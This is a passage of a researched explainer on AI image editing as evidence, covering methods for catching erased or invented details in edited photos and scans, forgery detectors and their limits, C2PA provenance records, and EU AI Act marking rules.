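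A real edit that redraws gravel or leaves can cause a large pixel error without changing any relevant fact. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, tried SSIM and a version of pixel error on small patches of medical scans. They found no pattern that reliably separated patches with false or missing structures from faithful ones.

### sFRC: comparing scans at different levels of detail

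Kc and colleagues at the FDA developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), which is meant for developers of CT and MRI equipment and software. The FDA added it to its catalogue of tools for testing medical devices in September 2025.

The method relies on the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves carry the general shading, and fine ones carry edges and texture. sFRC takes matching patches from the restored scan and a reference scan, and measures how well they agree at each level of fineness q:

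FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the patches' Fourier transforms, which list the strength and position of each wave. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum runs over the waves of fineness q, which form a ring in the transform. A value of 1 means the two patches have the same pattern at that fineness, and a value near 0 means their patterns are unrelated.

Agreement usually falls as the detail gets finer. The software finds the level of detail at which agreement drops below a set threshold, which is 0.5 for the CT scans. If that level is too coarse, the software draws a red box around the patch.

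To decide what counts as too coarse, Kc and colleagues consulted a medical officer and marked false plaques, indentations and distorted shapes in five CT images. They set the threshold just high enough to catch every marked patch, then later relaxed it slightly, to 0.33 cycles per millimetre, which corresponds to a pattern repeating every 3 millimetres. For MRI, they tuned the settings to match a map of errors derived from imaging theory. They used patches of 64 by 64 pixels for CT and 48 by 48 for MRI, because patches of 96 by 96 or more tended to miss errors and patches of 32 by 32 or less raised more false alarms.

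In the CT test, researchers reduced the resolution of 188 images fourfold, then used two neural networks to try to restore it. In the MRI test, they reconstructed four brain scans from all, half or a third of the usual data. The CT figures below are for images with sharper detail than those the networks were trained on.

| Scan and method | PSNR (decibels) | Patches flagged by sFRC |
|---|---|---|
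| CT, ordinary bicubic enlargement | 32.9 | 39.0% |
| CT, first network (SRGAN) | 33.7 | 6.5% |
| CT, second network (SR-WGAN) | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, conventional, full data | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, conventional, half the data | 29.2 | 11.2% |
| MRI, conventional, a third of the data | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, neural network, a third of the data | 28.2 | 21.9% |

The second CT network had a clearly better PSNR than the first but slightly more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flags may be false alarms. Both networks did better on smoother images like those in their training data, with 3.7% and 4.2% of patches flagged. In one error, the first network rendered an area of fat as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where it doesn't belong, so this could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

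The MRI network improved on conventional processing of the same data, but its scans had about 20 times as many flagged patches as conventional scans made from full data. Its PSNR was only 2.4 decibels lower.

A flag means that fine detail does not match the reference, whether software erased it, invented it or never recovered it, so the flagged share is not a count of invented structures. Bicubic enlargement had by far the most flags in the CT test, even though it only blurs and cannot add a false plaque learned from training images. Kc and colleagues had no complete list of true errors, so they could not calculate how many errors sFRC misses. The five images they used for tuning also came from the same patient as the CT test images, which makes the test easier than one on a new patient.

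sFRC did miss some visible errors. In a series of CT slices, it overlooked several in one slice but flagged the same regions in slices nearby. A claimant's single photo offers no such second chance. The FDA's page says that the MRI flags "overlap fully" with the regions identified by imaging theory, but the paper describes the overlap as large and incomplete, with errors that one or both methods missed.

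If an editor multiplies every value in a patch by the same amount, or adds a constant, the agreement at every fineness above zero stays at 1. Plain brightening of the driver's photo would therefore raise no flag, while a missing dent could. But sFRC would probably flag many harmless patches on the car door, because the finest waves in smooth paint contain little except noise, and noise rarely matches between two pictures. The FDA says it has validated sFRC only for restoring low-resolution or incomplete scans, and that the tool is not a deepfake detector. To use it on claim photos, someone would have to tune it on photographs with known erased and invented damage.

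### Comparing text and damage

Other checks compare what the two pictures show. For a serial number, software can read the characters in both and compare them one by one. This catches an 8 changed to a B, which would barely affect any pixel score, but it depends on accurate reading. If the software misreads 1% of characters, it has an 18% chance of making at least one error when reading a ten-character number in two pictures, so a person should look at enlarged crops before concluding that the number changed. If the characters are blurred in the original but sharp in the edited picture, the check should report that the original doesn't support the new reading.

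To check whether an edit changed signs of damage or disease, an insurer or hospital can run the same detector on both pictures. If it finds a dent only in the original, the editor may have erased it, and if it finds one only in the edited picture, the editor may have added it. But detectors also miss dents that are still there. Suppose a detector finds 90% of visible dents, its misses in the two pictures are independent, and an editor erases 10 dents out of 1,000. The check would catch 9 of the 10. It would also find about 89 of the 990 surviving dents in the original but not in the edited picture, so only about one in eleven apparent erasures would be real. That share should be higher in practice, because detectors tend to miss the same faint dents in both pictures. Comparing the detector's confidence scores instead of its yes-or-no answers would also help.

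*EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general version of this check. An object detector locates the same objects in both pictures, and the system measures how closely the background and the objects that should not have changed match the original. To judge whether an editor had followed the request, the system combined the detector with a vision-language model. Its judgments agreed with people's 81.3% of the time, compared with 75.2% for a vision-language model alone and 85.5% between one person and another. These figures cover only the requested change, so they don't show how well the system detects unrequested changes. The system also compares general features of whole objects, so a door with its dent removed could still score as very similar to the original.

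The same study illustrates why a visual quality score is a bad way to check an edited picture against its original. When asked only to change a background to a library, GPT-Image-1 also beautified the picture, while FLUX.1 Kontext kept the original appearance. Beautifying tends to raise an editor's score from a model of human preferences, so Chen and colleagues left visual quality out of their overall score.

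### Asking a vision-language model what changed

A detector finds only the kinds of mark it was trained to find, but a vision-language model can, in principle, list any difference in plain words, including ones nobody thought to look for. Early models did this badly. *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) collected human descriptions of 783 edits and asked models from 2024 and early 2025 to list every difference. People found about six differences per edit, while the models listed between one and three on average. The best model found 12% of the differences people had found. For every model, at least 58% of the differences it listed matched nothing in the human descriptions. The models did worst when the edit had removed something, which is a serious weakness when the concern is that evidence was erased.

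Newer models are much better, but their results depend heavily on the kind of change. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) showed 11 models 1,543 pairs of pictures and asked them to choose the true difference from four options, one of which was always "no difference". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The last row gives the score of a program that saw only the capitalisation and punctuation of the options.

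| | Texture | Something appears or disappears | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.6 | 75.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 61.7 | 86.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3 | 68.7 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.5 | 53.2 | 83.3 |
| Guess from punctuation | 32.8 | 61.2 | 33.5 |

Most of the texture questions used portraits that Wan and colleagues had smoothed, much as a beautifying editor would. Grok 4.3 did well on text but missed most of the smoothing. The results for things that appear or disappear are harder to interpret because the wording of the options gave away many answers. GPT-5.4 barely outscored the program that never saw a picture.

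This test is easier than checking evidence in one way, because the correct difference was always among the options, while an insurer's model would have to find the missing dent without a hint. Every pair also contained a real change, so the test could not measure how often a model reports a difference between two identical pictures.

People still do better than AI models at careful comparison. In *VLM-SubtleBench* (Kim, Lee and Park, 2026), a test that included product defects and chest X-rays, people answered 95.5% of questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the best model, GPT-5-thinking. In experiments with simple shapes, an older model, GPT-4o, needed a brightness change of about 25% of the full scale to exceed 70% accuracy, and was close to guessing at 5%. The dent in the garage photo differs in brightness from the door by about 8%.

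Kim and colleagues also tried giving a model the kind of difference map described above. A plain map barely changed GPT-5's average accuracy. Drawing boxes around the largest changes raised its accuracy on missing or added objects from 75% to 87%, but lowered it on several other kinds of question. The boxes often landed in the wrong place when the two pictures differed greatly in brightness or quality. A brightened claim photo has this problem, so software should correct the brightness before drawing boxes.

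### How far model judges agree with people

Developers often use vision-language models to grade edits, and report good agreement with human graders. In *ACE-LoRA* (2026), a model judge and human experts ranked pairs of edits the same way 83% of the time, ranging from 70% to 95% across six kinds of task. That test used only 90 edits and asked which edit in each pair was better overall. A judge could agree with people on that question and still miss that an edit had removed a scratch, especially if the people missed it too.

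A single grade can also hide an obvious change. Nair and colleagues describe an editor that was asked to change a person's hairstyle but also changed the hair colour. The model judge graded both the requested change and the preservation of everything else, and the final score, the lower of the two grades, was still 0.8 out of 1. The researchers' separate lists of each picture's features exposed the error.

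The way edits are presented can also sway an AI model's judgment of them. Huang and colleagues tested five model judges on 1,196 edits. When they swapped the order of two edits, one judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its decisions about which was better, compared with 10.5% when they repeated the question unchanged. All five judges gave an edit higher ratings when told falsely that most reviewers liked it.

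Huang and colleagues also counted it as bias when a judge lowered its rating because of a small sticker they had added to the picture. This was reasonable for their purpose, since the sticker did not affect the requested edit. But when the picture is evidence, lowering the rating for an added sticker is correct. Anyone using a model to compare an original with its edit should therefore ask about specific differences instead of overall quality, repeat the question with the pictures in the opposite order, and leave out any claim about how good the edit is.

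### Choosing and combining checks

| Check | Catches | Misses | Needs, besides both pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for the whole picture | Widespread damage | Small erased or invented marks | Alignment |
| Pixel error in patches | Strong local changes | Faint marks among compression errors | Alignment and a correction for the requested change |
| sFRC | Fine detail that no longer matches | Errors spread thinly over several patches | A threshold tuned on known errors in similar pictures |
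| Reading text in both pictures | Changed characters | Everything except text | Text that is legible in the original |
| Damage or lesion detector | Gain or loss of marks it was trained to find | Unfamiliar or very faint marks | A detector tested on similar pictures |
| Vision-language model | Many kinds of change, including unexpected ones | Small, faint or smoothed details | Repeated questions and a person to confirm the answers |

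An insurer could start by comparing patches of the two pictures, which takes little computation and doesn't require guessing what the editor might have changed. A damage detector and a text reader could then examine the patches that differ most, and a person could view enlarged pairs of any that remain doubtful. Some evidence suggests that enlargement helps models too. When Yosef and colleagues had a model describe the edited area at three levels of zoom, the system identified the main change, which was the one the user had asked for, in 75% of edits, compared with 39% for the best model working from the full pictures. The location of that change was known, whereas software checking for an erased dent would first have to find the right place to zoom in.

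## Judging a picture when the original is missing

The checks in the previous section all need the original, but a claims handler, house buyer or juror often has only the edited file. No-reference detection means trying to tell from that file alone whether and where someone altered the picture. Detectors do well on many test sets, especially when AI has redrawn the whole picture. They are much worse at finding a small erasure, and no detector can recover what the scene looked like before the edit.

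### What detectors look for

**Decoder traces.** Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain that an AI editor's compressed code stores little of a camera sensor's random grain, so the redrawn picture has less very fine detail than a photograph. They measured this in parts of pictures that nobody had asked the editor to change. A simple test of how strong the detail is at each scale distinguished redrawn backgrounds from original ones with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the probability that an altered picture scores higher than an unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

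Some pixels in a camera sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in every photo the camera takes. An examiner with other photos from the same camera can estimate this pattern and look for areas where editing may have removed it. A phone's own noise reduction can also weaken the pattern.

**Lighting and geometry.** In sunlight, a straight line from any point on a shadow through the point that cast it leads back to the sun, and parallel edges of a room recede towards a common point. An object added to the picture may break these rules, but checking them usually won't reveal an erased dent, because a smooth car door is as consistent with them as a dented one.

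**Learned features.** Many detectors are neural networks that learn what separates real pictures from generated ones, and they may learn something irrelevant. For *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues trained a detector on genuine photos from product reviews and on AI-generated ones. It scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09. But the genuine photos were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test photos to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly been recognising the file format.

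### AI use, location and altered facts

A detector's flag is at best evidence that AI processed the picture, though people may take it as proof of deception. The flag alone does not establish where the picture changed or whether the change altered a fact.

A detector can correctly flag a photo as AI-processed even when the photo still shows what happened. For example, a phone might use AI to remove grain from a photo of a dented door without removing the dent. In an extreme test of this, Nebioglu and colleagues encoded and decoded real photographs without editing them. One detector flagged 91% of the results, compared with 1% of the untouched photographs.

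The opposite error occurred with a photograph of a storefront in China. An edit had removed two parked vehicles, and someone submitted the result as proof that a fire hazard was gone. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on the original and the edited photo. None both accepted the original and rejected the edit.

A map of the edited area can show where a picture was changed, but not what was there before. Even if software correctly marks a car door as redrawn, the original door may have had a dent, a reflection or a patch of mud.

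### Detectors that depend on the untouched area

Nebioglu and colleagues tested whether detectors respond to the content AI has drawn or to side effects elsewhere in the picture. They had AI models redraw one region in each of 30,000 photographs of faces, streets, rooms and other scenes. The usual process also re-encodes the rest of the picture, so they made a masked composite of each edit, which kept the same AI-drawn region but restored the original pixels everywhere else.

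The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of real and edited pictures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Whole picture re-encoded | Untouched region kept |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Two commercial services | 91.4% and 92.6% | 54.8% and 55.5% |

The commercial services caught only 10% and 12% of the composites. B-Free appears to do better on average, but its accuracy was 56% on pictures where the edit covered no more than a fifth of the area. About three-quarters of the pictures were in this group, and most dents and damp patches would be too.

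Another comparison shows that Corvi2023 was responding mainly to the re-encoded background rather than the AI-drawn content. Its flag rate was 89% for the edited pictures and 88% when the researchers put the real content back into the edited region but left the re-encoded background. When they kept the AI-drawn content and restored the background instead, the rate fell to 11%.

Training on composites helps, but not enough. After such training, B-Free reached 84.7% on edits by models it had seen and 61.2% on edits by one it had not. The main experiment used older editing models, but accuracy fell similarly with two newer ones. The study did not include commercial editors that redraw the whole picture.

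### Faithful edits are harder to flag

Restoring the original pixels outside an edit's mask makes the picture more faithful, but it also removes the traces that most detectors depend on. In the same experiment, restoring those pixels cut a standard measure of visible difference from the original by 48% to 67%, depending on the set of photographs. Some widely used editing programs already keep the original pixels outside the mask, so people can produce hard-to-detect edits without intending to hide anything.

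If an insurer rejects every photo a detector flags, a claimant who adds a false dent and leaves the rest of the photo alone is more likely to pass than an honest driver who brightened the whole picture.

A pass is also worth little when edits are confined. Corvi2023 flagged 11% of composites and 1% of real photographs. If 5% of an insurer's photos were composites of this kind, the probability that an unflagged photo was one of them would be

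(0.05 × 0.89) / (0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 4.5%

so a clean result would lower the insurer's suspicion by only half a percentage point.

A confined edit is better for evidence than one that redraws the background. A redrawn background lets an examiner see that AI was involved, but it also destroys real detail that someone may later need.

### Tests on refund photos, documents and news pictures

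Pictures sent to insurers and marketplaces have usually been through an app that resized or compressed them. Kuturin and colleagues studied the photos that marketplaces use to approve refunds. After correcting the file-format problem, they saved 3,000 pictures in eight ways and ran their improved detector on every version. For 33% of the pictures, the verdict depended on how the file was saved. Most of these were AI-generated, but the published figures imply that about 7% of the genuine photos were also affected, so an honest customer's refund could depend on which app sent the photo.

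The same detector flagged 142 (39%) of 368 photos with local edits. It was designed to catch wholly generated photos, so this test was outside its intended use, but a dishonest customer may need only a local edit to fake a defect.

AI redrawing is harder to detect in documents than in everyday photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI models redraw 545 photographed documents, such as receipts and tickets, and 545 everyday photographs. They adjusted six detectors so that each accepted 95% of genuine pictures. The best detector then caught 59% of the redrawn documents and 73% of the redrawn photographs. At one model's lightest level of redrawing, it caught only 23% of the documents. Many detectors examine only the centre of a picture, and in documents the strongest traces of redrawing were often elsewhere.

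Edits to a few characters are even harder to detect. *AIForge-Doc* (2026) used AI to change numbers on receipts and forms. TruFor, a general forgery detector, had an AUC of 0.751. DocTamper, which is made for documents, had an AUC of 0.563, compared with 0.98 on its own test set. The two detectors scored 0.599 and 0.585 in a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with the newer GPT-Image-2, reported in ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

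In the broadest recent test, Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that had circulated online, most connected with public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the AI pictures on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine ones. General-purpose AI models did better. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60% and wrongly flagged 1.6%.

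Part of that advantage came from context. Some of the pictures were embedded in social media posts, and cropping away the post lowered the general models' average detection rate by 12.8 percentage points, because they had used watermarks and captions. They also used information about events. One model rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Models have no comparable information about a stranger's car door. When Yu and colleagues compared 20 edited photos with their originals, most of the detectors accepted both versions of 17 photos.

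Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on insurance photos or property listings.

### EviDet: locating and explaining an edit

When a detector gives only a score, a claimant has nothing to dispute, so researchers are building detectors that also mark the suspicious area and explain the verdict. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most accurate.

EviDet shrinks a picture to 60%, 75% and 90% of its size, enlarges each version, and records how the fine detail changes, because generated areas tend to change differently from areas captured by a camera. It combines this record with features from a large vision network and scores each of 1,024 patches by how strongly the patch supports a verdict of "fake". During training, the program repeatedly hides some of the patches. The verdict should hold when only the high-scoring patches remain and weaken when they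 are removed. A language model writes an explanation based on the map of scores.

EviDet was 99.4% accurate at sorting a large collection of social media pictures into real, wholly generated and tampered. The area it marked as tampered and the true tampered area overlapped by 64% of the total area they covered. EviDet also performed well after ordinary handling, scoring 94 out of 100 after heavy JPEG compression and 93 after the pictures were halved in size, on a measure that combines missed and false detections. Strong noise reduced the score to 81.

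These results come from training and testing on the same collection. Small marks are a further problem because EviDet crops each picture to a square and reduces it to 512 by 512 pixels. For a phone photo of 4032 by 3024 pixels, that discards a quarter of the frame and shrinks the rest almost sixfold in each dimension. A scratch 4 pixels wide becomes less than one pixel wide before the analysis begins.

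The written explanations are less reliable than the verdicts. On a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared the faults named in the explanations with those that human annotators had marked. When they made the language model rely more on the map, the share of named faults that were unsupported fell from 73% to 54%.

EviDet also failed in two published examples. In one, it correctly found that someone had altered a stop sign, and its map was strongest there, but its explanation extended the edit to the signpost and two nearby pedestrians. In a court case, that error could discredit a genuine part of the picture. In the other, EviDet judged a wholly generated scene of a tent in a field to be real. Its explanation cited the consistent sunlight, natural shadows and realistic fabric, which would have given a doubtful reader reasons to believe the picture.

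A heatmap is meant to highlight the areas behind a detector's verdict, but it needs testing. Kuturin and colleagues removed the highlighted areas and checked whether the detector's score changed more than it did after removing random ones. On edited pictures, no heatmap method beat random choice for one detector, while 12 of 17 did for another. EviDet did well on a similar test, where removing its chosen patches lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.79, compared with 0.05 for random patches. This shows that the detector used those patches, which is useful to know in an appeal, but it may still have misjudged them.

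### What people notice

Nebioglu and colleagues also showed single pictures to 153 people and asked whether each was real or AI-edited. The participants were right about 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the edits with a re-encoded background and 56.2% of the composites.

People caught 56.2% of the composites, which the researchers describe as close to guessing and similar to the roughly 55% accuracy of the automated detectors. This comparison understates people's accuracy because the detectors' figure averages results for edited and real pictures. Averaged the same way, the human results come to about 64%. People caught far more composites than the commercial services did, but they also called 28% of real photographs edited, a rate of false accusations that would be intolerable for an insurer.

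Human viewers also relied partly on side effects outside the edited area. In pictures of faces, restoring that area lowered their success by 15.5 percentage points, because re-encoding had visibly damaged faces there. For indoor scenes, the difference was only 0.6 points.

People can look directly at an edit without recognising it. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, used webcams to track the gaze of 59 people while they judged whether AI had modified a picture. Some edits were plausible, such as replacing a dog with a cat, and others were absurd, such as replacing it with a toaster. The size of an edit mainly affected how much people looked at it, while its plausibility mainly affected whether they recognised it as fake. In 1,704 trials with edited pictures, people looked at the edited area 1,381 times but gave only 841 correct answers, so they looked at the edit and missed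 it at least 540 times. Webcam tracking is imprecise, but the finding is discouraging for anyone checking a beautified photo, because edits such as a cleaned-up wall are extremely plausible.

Experience may not help people much in spotting AI edits by appearance. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced loan reviewers 134 bank statements, tax forms and similar files in which AI had changed the applicant's identity. The reviewers cited a real trace of the edit in only 14 of their 132 judgements, and every one of those traces was a mismatch between account or taxpayer numbers. In several reviews they also mentioned cropped-looking text or odd backgrounds, but the genuine statements had the same features.

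The study is tiny, tested PDFs rather than photographs, and included no unaltered files. Its researchers are affiliated with Scam.ai, a company with an interest in the subject. Still, the result favours checking claim photos against repair records over closely inspecting the paint in them.

### What a flag is worth to an insurer

The value of a flag depends on how common altered pictures are. As an illustration, suppose 5% of claim photos are altered, and a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the unaltered ones (its specificity). Of 10,000 photos, 500 are altered and the detector flags 450 of those. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 unaltered photos. The share of flagged photos that are altered is

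450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 49%

The table repeats the calculation with measured error rates, still assuming that 5% of photos are altered.

| Detector | Altered photos flagged | Unaltered photos flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Altered photos missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative detector | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
| Best detector on documents, from Fu and colleagues | 297 | 475 | 38% | 203 |
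| Gemini-3.8-Flash, from Yu and colleagues | 300 | 149 | 67% | 200 |
| Average visual detector, from Yu and colleagues | 138 | 1,102 | 11% | 362 |

None of these rates comes from claim photos, so an insurer would need to measure its own.

An insurer that denied every flagged claim in the illustrative case would turn down 475 people who had submitted unaltered photos. Many of the other 450 may be honest too, because "altered" includes photos that someone only brightened. If four-fifths of the altered photos were honest edits, and the detector caught honest and fraudulent edits equally well, only 90 of the 925 denials would involve fraud.

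Requiring a second detector to agree probably helps less than it would if detectors made their mistakes independently, because they tend to fail on the same pictures. With independent mistakes, about 94% of the photos flagged by two detectors with these error rates would be altered. But in the test by Yu and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 37% of AI pictures. False alarms probably overlap as well, since one phone's noise reduction could trigger several detectors.

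The flag is more useful for deciding which claims to check further. In the example, the insurer could ask 925 claimants for the original file, a new photo or an inspection of the car, and leave the other 9,075 alone. It would still miss 50 altered photos, and a disproportionate share of those would probably have small, confined edits.

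## Signed edit histories and recoverable originals

A detector has to infer a picture's history from its pixels, but a camera or editor could record that history when it makes the file. This provenance record is signed data attached to the picture that states where it came from and what was done to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for such records. Researchers have also proposed a way for cameras to store enough data to undo their own AI processing. EU law now requires many AI tools to mark their output.

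### What a C2PA record contains

Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, calls each record a manifest and builds it from three parts. (C2PA has since published version 2.4, according to imgkey's *Specifications index*.)

The first part is a set of statements, called assertions, which can cover the camera model, the location, a thumbnail of the picture and a list of actions such as opening or cropping. The second part, the claim, lists the assertions. The third is a digital signature that the camera or editing program adds to the claim using a private key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate, and C2PA maintains a list of the certificate authorities it trusts.

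One assertion ties the manifest to its picture with a hash, a short number calculated from the bytes of the file. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. The manifest usually sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself, so the calculation skips the bytes that hold it. In one of C2PA's examples, it skips 4,213 bytes starting at position 9,960. Saving a JPEG again changes its bytes and breaks the match, even if nobody can see a difference.

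### One claim photo from camera to insurer

If the driver's phone supports the standard, it hashes the photo of the dented door, writes a manifest, signs it and embeds it in the file.

The driver then asks an AI editor for a brighter version. An editor that supports the standard writes a second manifest for the new file. The first action listed in that manifest must be "opened", with a link to exactly one parent picture, here the camera's photo. A later entry might record that the editor changed the picture with AI. The editor hashes the brightened file and signs the new claim. The camera's manifest stays in the file alongside the new one.

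The insurer's software starts with the latest manifest. It recalculates the hash, checks the signature, then follows the link to the camera's manifest and checks that signature too. The claims handler learns which phone model took the photo and which program later edited it with AI.

The software can't check the camera's hash because the insurer doesn't have the camera's file. The camera's thumbnail may help. If the thumbnail is 400 pixels wide and the photo was 4,032, a dent 200 pixels across in the photo is still about 20 pixels across in the thumbnail, but a scratch 4 pixels wide shrinks to less than half a pixel.

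A better option is to ask the driver for the camera's file. If its hash matches the one the phone signed, the insurer knows it has the right original and can compare the two pictures in detail.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key made these statements and that nobody has changed the statements or the file since, but not that the statements are true or complete. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that the standard attributes a program's own statements to the signer, so they deserve as much trust as the signer does.

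Even an honest signer may not know what a generative editor changed. An exposure setting fully describes an exposure adjustment, but a company that runs a generative editor knows only what request its model received and usually has no list of the resulting changes. The company can therefore truthfully sign "brightened with AI" on a photograph from which the model also removed a dent.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's sample entries are also general, such as "This video was edited in Premiere Pro". If the Westbrook drug photo had carried an entry like that, the police department would have known that the gibberish might come from software, but not that the packages had changed.

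The standard has an action called "removed", but it is for pictures that someone had earlier placed in a composition. Checking software rejects a manifest if this action doesn't link to such a picture, so an editor can't validly use it to record erasing a dent from a photograph.

Editors can also limit an entry to a rectangle, circle or polygon. For the Westbrook photo, ChatGPT could have recorded a rectangle around the badge. The record would have been valid despite the altered labels, because the C2PA check does not compare the pixels outside the rectangle with the parent picture. But anyone with the original could have used the rectangle as a mask when comparing the two pictures.

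Later signers may delete some assertions from earlier manifests if they declare the deletion. This can protect a claimant's home address, but it may also remove a location that the insurer wanted to check.

### Undoing the camera's own AI processing

A camera's signature covers the finished photo, including anything AI added before the phone saved it. If generative zoom changes the letters on a number plate, the phone will sign the wrong letters. In an earlier proposal, the camera stored a map of the pixels AI might have invented. The map shows viewers where to be careful, but not what was there before. Masud and colleagues designed a way to recover the picture from before the AI changes.

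While taking a photo, the phone briefly holds both the picture before generative processing, x, and the finished one, y. The method trains a very small neural network on that one photo to predict the difference between them. For the pixel at row i and column j, the recovered value is

x̂ᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ − Θ(i, j, Φ(y)ᵢⱼ)

Φ is an encoder that describes each pixel and its surroundings with 64 numbers. Θ is a small network that turns those numbers and the pixel's position into a correction. The manufacturer would train a separate encoder for each kind of processing, such as zoom or night photography, and the phone would adjust only Θ for each photo. The phone would save both Φ and Θ in the file, where they take up 180 kilobytes whatever the size of the picture. Anyone with the file could later run the finished photo through them.

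The table compares this method with a much larger network (64 megabytes) designed to reverse the processing from the finished photo alone. Each entry gives the accuracy in decibels and the corresponding typical error in levels out of 255.

| Processing | With data stored at capture | Finished photo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom on ordinary scenes | 33.0 (6 levels) | 32.3 (6 levels) |
| Zoom on text | 31.3 (7 levels) | 27.2 (11 levels) |
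| Brightening of dark scenes | 36.3 (4 levels) | 23.0 (18 levels) |

The stored data help most with dark scenes, because a brightened photo doesn't show how dark the original was. They hardly help with zoom on ordinary scenes.

The error for dark scenes is low, but it grows when a viewer brightens the recovered picture, which is necessary to see much in it. Brightening the picture fivefold turns an error of 4 levels into 20, as large as the contrast of the dent in the garage photo. A dent covering thousands of pixels could still be visible, but a thin scratch might not be.

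In the published examples, the method recovered details that zoom had changed or removed. In one picture, zoom had changed the word "mail" on a distant sheet of text to "mall", and a photo taken from closer up confirmed that "mail" was right. In another, zoom had removed the strap of a bag. With a badly blurred number plate, the method would recover only the blur, which is still useful because it would show an examiner that the camera had never recorded the sharp letters.

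A phone could also store a compressed picture of the difference between x and y. In a test on zoomed 12-megapixel photos, this took 416 kilobytes to reach 34.7 decibels, while the small networks reached 35.1 decibels with 180 kilobytes. For zoomed photos, an even simpler option is to keep the small picture that the zoom started from, which has only a sixteenth as many pixels as the result of a fourfold enlargement.

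The method is still far from working on a phone. Adjusting Θ took about three seconds per photo on a desktop graphics processor, and Masud and colleagues did not test it on phone hardware. They tested it on only 50 ordinary scenes, 200 artificial pictures of text and 50 dark scenes. They also left protection against tampering to others. A C2PA signature could provide that protection if the phone saved the networks in the file before hashing it, because any later change to them would break the match.

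### How records get lost

Manifests and stored networks are both kept inside the file, so an app that strips metadata removes them. C2PA acknowledges that pictures can lose their manifests this way but gives no figure for how often. If an app keeps the manifest but recompresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. A service that supports the standard can avoid this by adding its own manifest, with a "transcoded" action and a link to the previous one.

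The standard also lets a company recover a lost manifest by keeping a copy in an online repository. The company can look up the copy from an invisible watermark in the picture or from a fingerprint, a set of measurements that stays similar in near-duplicates. But a fingerprint that stays similar after compression may also stay similar after an editor removes a scratch. A match can help an insurer find the right record, though it doesn't show that the picture is unchanged.

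Using the standard is voluntary, and a full history requires the camera, the editor and the upload service all to support it. If each independently did so for half of all photos, an invented rate, one photo in eight would reach the insurer with its history intact. An insurer could measure the real rates for its own customers by sending signed test photos through the phones, editors and messaging apps they use most. A list of supported products would not be enough, because people may leave optional features, such as Apple's signing mode for the iPhone, turned off.

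Until signed edit histories are common, a missing one is poor evidence of fraud, because an honest claimant may have sent the photo through an app that removed the history.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for marking AI-made content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain two duties that affect edited photos. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

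Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names, must mark pictures that their systems generate or manipulate so that software can recognise them, and must provide a means of detection. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deep fakes. An estate agent can be a deployer, but the driver, who is editing a photo for a personal claim, probably isn't.

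Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Pictures made before 2 August don't need marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

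Providers don't have to mark "standard editing" or changes that leave the content and its meaning substantially intact. The European Commission gives lightening, darkening, sharpening for clarity and noise removal as examples. Removing or inserting an object requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning, and so does altering a person's skin colour.

The request was to lighten the driver's photo, which is exempt, but the editor also removed the dent, which changes what the picture means to an insurer. The guidelines call for assessing case by case how the content changed, so on a sensible reading the editor should mark this picture. But a provider that sorts edits by the wording of the request would leave it unmarked, along with every other brightened photo that had lost something important. The provider would have to compare each output with its source to sort edits by result. Marking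 every output of a generative editor would be simpler and safer.

Sharpening raises the same difficulty when it turns a blurred number plate into a readable one. The exempt examples also include technical processing and reconstruction of images in medical devices, so a hospital shouldn't expect an Article 50 mark on a scan that AI has denoised.

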